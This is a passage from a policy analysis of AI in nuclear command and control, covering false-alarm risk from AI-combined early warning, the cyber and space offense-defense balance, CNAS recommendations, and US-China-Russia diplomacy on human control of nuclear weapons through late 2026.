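Shanahan, too, fears miscalculation caused by bad information. He and AI Frontiers therefore disagree less than their difference in emphasis suggests, and neither expects a machine to order a nuclear launch.

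### When two warnings become one

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone brings down or misleads the whole system. Early warning systems use both satellites and radars to avoid having one. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day, and the two are independent, the chance that both will give a false alarm on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million, which is about once in 2,700 years.

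Now suppose both sensors send their data to one AI system, which shows officers a single combined picture. Each day, the AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly showing that both sensors have confirmed an attack. Added to the existing 1 in a million, this makes the daily risk of a false alarm about 101 in a million, or once in 27 years. The risk is about a hundred times what it was, even though the AI is ten times as reliable as either sensor. It rises because the AI can cause a false alarm by itself, whereas one sensor's error does so only if the other sensor makes one too.

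A human in the loop might not help much. If officers caught half of the AI's false alarms, they would only halve the risk. To reduce the risk to 2 in a million, they would have to catch 99 out of 100, which they could hardly do without independent information to check the AI against.

It would also be hard to prove that the AI was reliable enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 in a million per day, engineers would need about 3 million days of testing without an error, or more than 8,000 years in real time. Simulations are much faster, but they cover only the conditions their designers thought of, and the designers of Petrov's system had not allowed for the sunlight that caused its false alarm.

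AI could also make false alarms rarer, depending on where engineers put it. If each sensor had its own AI that removed nine out of ten false alarms, and the two sensor systems stayed independent, both would raise a false alarm together only 1 time in 100 million. Agahi describes software that could be used this way. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other software could detect faulty sensors.

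But independence is easy to lose. Two AIs trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistakes. In the original example without AI, the risk of false agreement would be ten times as high if 1 in 100 of the satellites' false alarms coincided with one from the radars, rather than 1 in 1,000.

The Pentagon seems to be moving toward combining its sources of intelligence. Agahi reports that its Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would merge satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections analysts might miss. Whether this creates a single point of failure depends largely on whether officers can still check the sensors directly. Computers created this kind of risk long before modern AI. In November 1979, a training scenario got into NORAD's live computers, and its displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers could check directly with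 the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

### Does AI help the attacker or the defender?

According to offense-defense theory, countries have less reason to attack when technology favors defenders. A common rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times as many troops as the defender. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, looked for a similar answer for cyber conflict and didn't find one. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders design their own networks and can watch everything that happens on them. AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others.

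In CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), Caleb Withers concluded that AI had so far helped cyber defenders on balance, but that this might not last. The best AI is becoming expensive to run, and a defender has to protect everything while an attacker can spend the same money on one weak spot. AI could also carry out an attack from start to finish, without the months of planning that sophisticated attacks have needed. And AI is unreliable, which matters more to a defender who must keep a network working than to an attacker who doesn't mind breaking things.

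When Withers wrote this in September 2025, AI systems were only beginning to be able to carry out complex attacks alone, though Withers described progress as rapid, with no sign of slowing. Tests of how well AI can attack a network don't by themselves show whether AI favors attackers or defenders, because the result might be different if the defender used an equally good model.

Nuclear networks differ from company networks in ways that weaken some of Withers's arguments. If a thorough search for weaknesses cost $10,000 per system, searching all of the Air Force's 100 or so NC3 systems would cost about $1 million, which a nuclear power could easily afford. Attackers also have to be more careful, because accidental damage to a launch network could start a nuclear war. But the reliability problem is worse for defenders here than almost anywhere else, since an AI that wrongly shut down part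 of the network during a crisis might cause the damage an attacker intended.

In space, AI adds little to an attacker's ability to find satellites, because most follow predictable orbits. It could help defenders more, by managing large fleets and rerouting messages when some satellites fail. Fleet size probably matters more than the AI managing it. Shaw and colleagues note that SpaceX has more than 8,000 satellites in orbit, whereas governments operated fewer than 500 in the 1990s. An attacker would struggle to shoot down thousands of satellites but could disable many at once with a cyberattack that exploits a flaw in their shared software.

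AI could help missile defense interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys, though it would have to do so well enough to offset the low cost of decoys. Success could be destabilizing, because a technology that favors defense is reassuring only if it protects the ability to retaliate. Defending missile silos makes a country's second strike more secure, but defending cities can make its rival's second strike less secure. If an American first strike would leave China with 15 missiles and American defenses could stop 20, China could no longer count on retaliating.

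Beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can be dangerous even when they are wrong. AI Frontiers points out that before the First World War, many people thought railroads and fast-firing artillery favored the attacker, which encouraged governments to move quickly. In fact, those technologies favored the defender. If leaders now believe that AI rewards whoever strikes first, they may act on that belief before anyone has tested it.

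### Rating two uses

Software that schedules missile maintenance and AI that combines early-warning data make a useful comparison:

| | Maintenance scheduling | Combined early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | Mechanics usually have days to inspect a part and overrule the software | Officers have minutes and may see only the AI's picture |
| Single point of failure | Unlikely, unless the software overlooks the same fault in every missile | Likely, unless officers can check the sensors directly |
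| Offense-defense balance | Little effect, though a stolen list of missiles under repair would help an attacker | Mixed, since better warning protects the second strike but the system is an attractive target for hackers |

Combined early warning is clearly riskier on the first two factors and not clearly safer on the third, so it ranks as the more dangerous use. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion. It rates logistics and predictive maintenance as low-risk and identifies AI outputs that feed rapid decisions and that people can't check as a greater concern. Most people would probably have guessed this ranking without the three factors.

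Combined early warning and AI that tracks submarines are harder to compare. Analysts could spend weeks checking the tracker's results in peacetime, and one mistaken detection wouldn't mislead a whole command system. But if the tracker worked well, it could threaten a rival's second strike. The factors don't determine how to weigh that threat against the risk of a false alarm, so analysts can use them to decide what to ask about uses this different, but not to rank them.

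The three factors work better for comparing two designs of the same use. All else being equal, a warning system that lets officers see the raw sensor data is safer than one that doesn't, because it gives them a chance to catch errors and removes a single point of failure.

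## The recommendations and what governments have done since

The CNAS report makes eight recommendations to Washington. The US could carry out four of them alone, one concerns allies, and three depend on rivals or wider international agreement. There is no sign that the report caused any of the decisions that followed it. Two of the most relevant commitments, a US statute and a joint statement with China, came before it.

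### What Washington can do alone

CNAS wants officials to learn more about AI, nuclear weapons and how the United States, China and Russia each combine them. Few people know both fields well. A Chinese journal article about AI "decision support" for missile units might describe software that schedules repairs or software that suggests targets. An analyst who can't tell which may report a danger that doesn't exist. More expertise would mainly reduce this risk of misjudging a rival. Building expertise is cheap and uncontroversial, but it is hard to tell when a government has enough.

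Another recommendation is to write policy and technical criteria that specify when and how people must be in the loop across everything the military does with nuclear weapons. This is broader than a promise that a person will approve any launch, because it also covers the officers who assess a warning and the analysts who brief them. A policy criterion could forbid officers to report an attack as confirmed until they have checked two sensors without AI. A technical criterion could, for example, require the military to suspend an AI system if officers miss more than five of 100 fake AI errors that trainers insert into a year's exercises. Someone would have to justify that limit, which a general promise to keep a human in the loop does not require.

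US law and policy call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons but set no standard for judging whether that commitment has been met. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defense act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. The provision sets no test and no penalty. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal spending on any AI system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress did not pass it.

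The word "informing" in the 2022 policy covers warning and intelligence, so the United States has at least recognized the problem. But Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote in September 2026 that the human-in-the-loop principle still had no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms. Unless the Pentagon has secret criteria, the United States has largely not carried out this recommendation.

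CNAS also wants AI included in oversight and reviews of the American arsenal. Such reviews influence which weapons the country buys, and those weapons can stay in service for decades. The US Navy expects to operate its Columbia-class submarines into the 2080s, so a review that considered only today's methods of finding submarines would not cover most of their service life. Reviewers could also ask the military for a list of every AI product that feeds into NC3, which would help them notice if several supposedly independent systems relied on the same model.

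The last of the four recommendations is to invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities, to strengthen defenses and give rivals less reason to attack. In a conventional war, China might want to disable American communications satellites that also carry nuclear orders. If AI could reroute the messages through several hundred other satellites within seconds, the attack would achieve little, and China would have less reason to attempt it. Washington could in this way reduce the risk from entanglement between conventional and nuclear systems without Beijing's consent.

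Defensive investments can look offensive. Software that finds flaws in American networks can find them in Chinese ones too. Space spending can also make China less sure of its ability to retaliate. Golden Dome, the missile defense plan that President Trump announced in January 2025, could have that effect if it worked. Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the plan among the ways in which nuclear powers are choosing deterrence over cooperation. More money for space therefore doesn't by itself show that Washington is doing what CNAS recommended.

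### Allies under the nuclear umbrella

Extended deterrence is a promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. CNAS recommends consulting closely with allies about how AI will affect this promise, for both nuclear and conventional forces.

An ally's AI could draw the United States into a nuclear crisis. South Korea, for example, plans to strike North Korean missiles before they launch if it detects an imminent attack. If it relied on AI to detect the preparations, and the software mistook an exercise for an attack, the United States might have to back South Korea in a war triggered by software that no American had inspected. Consultation could let officers from both countries test the software together and agree on what evidence would justify a strike. It could also help if an ally lost confidence in American protection because it thought AI had made American submarines easy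 to find.

Suitable forums exist, including NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and the Nuclear Consultative Group that Washington and Seoul set up in 2023. They meet in private, so outsiders can't easily judge how much time they spend on AI. The public changes in extended deterrence have concerned weapons and strategy. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen other European states' security. In August Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States would focus on limited nuclear options that offered a chance of managing escalation. Allies have a particular interest in knowing whether AI will help choose among those options, since a limited nuclear war might be fought on or near their territory.

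### The obstacles to dealing with rivals

The three remaining recommendations need other governments' cooperation. CNAS wants the United States to raise AI in nuclear diplomacy and nuclear risks in AI diplomacy, to promote norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear arsenals, and to develop a wide range of risk-reduction and crisis-management measures with China and Russia. The norms would mainly discourage dangerous uses of AI in NC3. Crisis mechanisms would matter most for entanglement, because a government could use them to explain that an attack on a dual-use satellite wasn't the start of a nuclear strike.

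CNAS names two obstacles: worsening American relations with China and Russia, and growing coordination between those two countries. Bad relations make each government suspect the other's proposals. Because China and Russia are coordinating, American negotiators may worry that anything they reveal to China will reach Russia. They may also be reluctant to accept a limit with one country while the other remains free to build.

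New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to Perry World House, the main obstacles to extending it were Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that China's buildup had made the US arsenal insufficient. Better relations with Moscow would not have resolved the concern about China.

Broader nuclear diplomacy did no better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries have given up the right to nuclear weapons, and the five recognized nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. Members hold a review conference about every five years. The May 2026 conference, like the previous two, ended without an agreed final document. Members couldn't agree even after the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, so they were unlikely to agree on rules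 for AI.

By November 2026 the leaders of the US, China and Russia were at least talking. Xi Jinping hosted Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on November 19, and Trump was due to meet Xi again in mid-December, for the fourth time that year. But the rivalry over AI continued, and the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips only three days before the summit.

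### Two sets of talks that rarely meet

The most specific commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, which does not include Russia, dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of what followed. The White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese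 account of the leaders' meeting included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control".

Beijing confirmed the dialogue and the channel the next day, in nearly the same words as Washington, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The article's headline likens the channel to a nuclear hotline, but neither government's description mentions nuclear weapons. The next step was to be a session in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on November 11 that the two countries would share testing methods there and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

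The Shenzhen summit produced a promise about nuclear risk, but how much the leaders agreed on AI is disputed. In their joint declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI.

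Bessent described a further agreement the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that both sides agreed a human must be involved before any "major military operation". The first promise would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might cover only large attacks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but it records no agreement on military decisions. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

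Countries without nuclear weapons have been more direct. In late 2025, more than 110 of them and their partners voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. US policy itself requires human control of nuclear weapons, so the US vote suggests that Washington objected to the UN setting terms for its nuclear forces rather than to human control. At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. All nine countries with nuclear weapons boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

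| | Who took part | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | US, China | Yes | Yes |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | US, China | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | US, China, Russia | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Trump–Xi understanding as Bessent described it, November 2026 | US, China | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Prohibition treaty conference, December 2026 | States without nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |

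The United States now has a dialogue with China about AI and the promise of a dialogue with China and Russia about nuclear risk. CNAS's recommendation to bring the two subjects together is still sensible, and carrying it out might only require adding an item to each agenda.

### Can anyone check a promise of human control?

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases, choose a missile and count its warheads. Inspectors couldn't check human control of nuclear launches in the same way. Suppose Chinese officers showed American visitors a launch console that did nothing until two people turned their keys. The visitors would learn how that console worked that day, but not whether another console existed, whether next month's software update would remove the keys, or whether the warning that prompted officers to turn them would come from an AI system that nobody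 had checked. To settle these questions, China would have to open its command network to the country most likely to attack it.

Perimeter is a discouraging precedent. Decades after the Soviet Union built it, published accounts still disagree about whether a person makes the final decision.

Governments could allow partial checks by publishing their rules for AI in nuclear command, how they test it, and what an officer must do before passing on a warning. Outsiders would then see any obvious gap or contradiction, and a defector or a leak might expose a lie. This is much weaker than inspection, but better than a single sentence in a summit statement.

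Nobody can verify compliance with the Biden–Xi statement, but both countries may still comply because most leaders have good reason to keep the launch decision for themselves. The promise probably doesn't require either country to give up anything it wants, which makes it easier to believe but less useful. Perry World House similarly observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one.

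A government would be most tempted to automate retaliation if it expected a first strike to kill its leaders. Moscow built Perimeter with such a strike in mind, yet Russia is not part of the 2024 US–China statement. Adding Russia would be more useful than having Washington and Beijing repeat the statement.

### A treaty, firebreaks or more time

Kimball would prefer to start with a formal commitment by the main nuclear powers to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. A treaty could outlast a change of president more easily than a summit statement, and negotiating one would force the parties to define "control". But a treaty would not solve the problem of verification. New START was binding and open to inspection, but Russia still suspended its participation in 2023.

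The prospects for a treaty are also poor. In November 2026, governments at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to keep negotiating but did not decide whether any rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The talks did not cover nuclear command, where governments guard their freedom of action even more closely.

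Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. For example, if the AI in a conventional targeting system proposed attacking an early-warning satellite, a firebreak within the system might hold the order until a senior officer had separately approved it. This would address entanglement directly, and a country could install it without waiting for a treaty. Similarly, the coded locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s reduced the danger of unauthorized use regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

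But a firebreak works only if its designers know what to protect. American engineers can't program a system to avoid a Chinese command post if they don't know the post handles nuclear warnings, and China may not want to tell them because the same information would help an attacker. The two countries could start with obvious cases, such as early-warning satellites, and accept an incomplete list, though even a complete one wouldn't stop a president from acting on a false report.

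A less prompt launch posture would protect better against false reports. A country that plans to launch on warning has to decide while the warning could still be wrong. If it plans to wait, it will learn within about half an hour that an alarm was false, because nothing will have exploded. This works whether the mistake came from AI, a radar or a training tape, and it doesn't depend on an officer spotting the error. Kimball would combine this change in posture with an agreement that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

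A country that waits could lose many of its silo-based missiles in a real first strike before it could use them. A country with submarines safely at sea can withstand that loss, but AI that made submarines easier to find would weaken the case for waiting. China's work on launch on warning suggests that it is moving away from waiting. A rival also can't verify a plan to wait, although it might be able to observe some physical steps, such as storing warheads away from their missiles.

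Of Kimball's proposals, waiting before retaliating would probably most reduce the danger from faulty AI warnings, but it is also among those militaries would find hardest to accept. Firebreaks would reduce the danger less but are more practical. Neither limits a rival's ability to hunt for submarines or mobile missiles, so governments would still need to address the nuclear balance separately.

### How much can modest steps do?

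Lonergan argues that people should judge the new US–China arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary and aim to prevent accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. Both countries can accept them partly because they don't restrain either side's AI or change which side is ahead.

An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an American AI agent searching for criminal hackers entered a Chinese military network by mistake and China suspected preparation for an attack. Washington could use the channel to promptly identify the agent and explain how to shut it down. That message alone might not convince Beijing, because a real attacker would also call the intrusion an accident. If the two countries had already shared testing methods and agreed on what records to provide, Chinese engineers could use them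 to check Washington's account.

The United States and China have some basis for cooperation. Lonergan points to a 2021 position paper in which China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Many American officials share these fears. But Beijing also worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule, so it may want to use the dialogue to discuss quite different incidents.

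Perry World House is more optimistic than most. It suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear field than on other AI questions or other nuclear ones. It also argues that diplomacy can keep up with AI, despite the common objection that the technology changes too fast. Nuclear risk depends on how fast militaries adopt AI, and they adopt it slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. Because much of the technology is commercial, some of its testing standards are already public, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing a secret program.

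The argument about adoption is convincing for NC3, where certification is slow, but less so for intelligence analysis, because a military can run a new model on old satellite images without rebuilding anything.

Channels also fail when people don't use them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A country that thinks silence gives it leverage, or that a hotline encourages its rival to take risks, may also refuse calls in a crisis over AI.

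A more basic criticism is that these measures address accidents, while much of the danger comes from deliberate choices. If Washington wants AI to help it find Chinese launchers, explaining that program more clearly won't reassure Beijing and may alarm it. An incident channel also won't protect a leader whose staff have unknowingly relied on a false AI summary, because there may be no incident to report until it is too late.

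Confidence-building is still worth pursuing, although for this reason it shouldn't be mistaken for a solution. The incident channel requires few resources and doesn't prevent the United States from setting stricter criteria for its own warning systems. It could adopt these criteria on its own, and they would protect against some errors that no agreement with Beijing could prevent.
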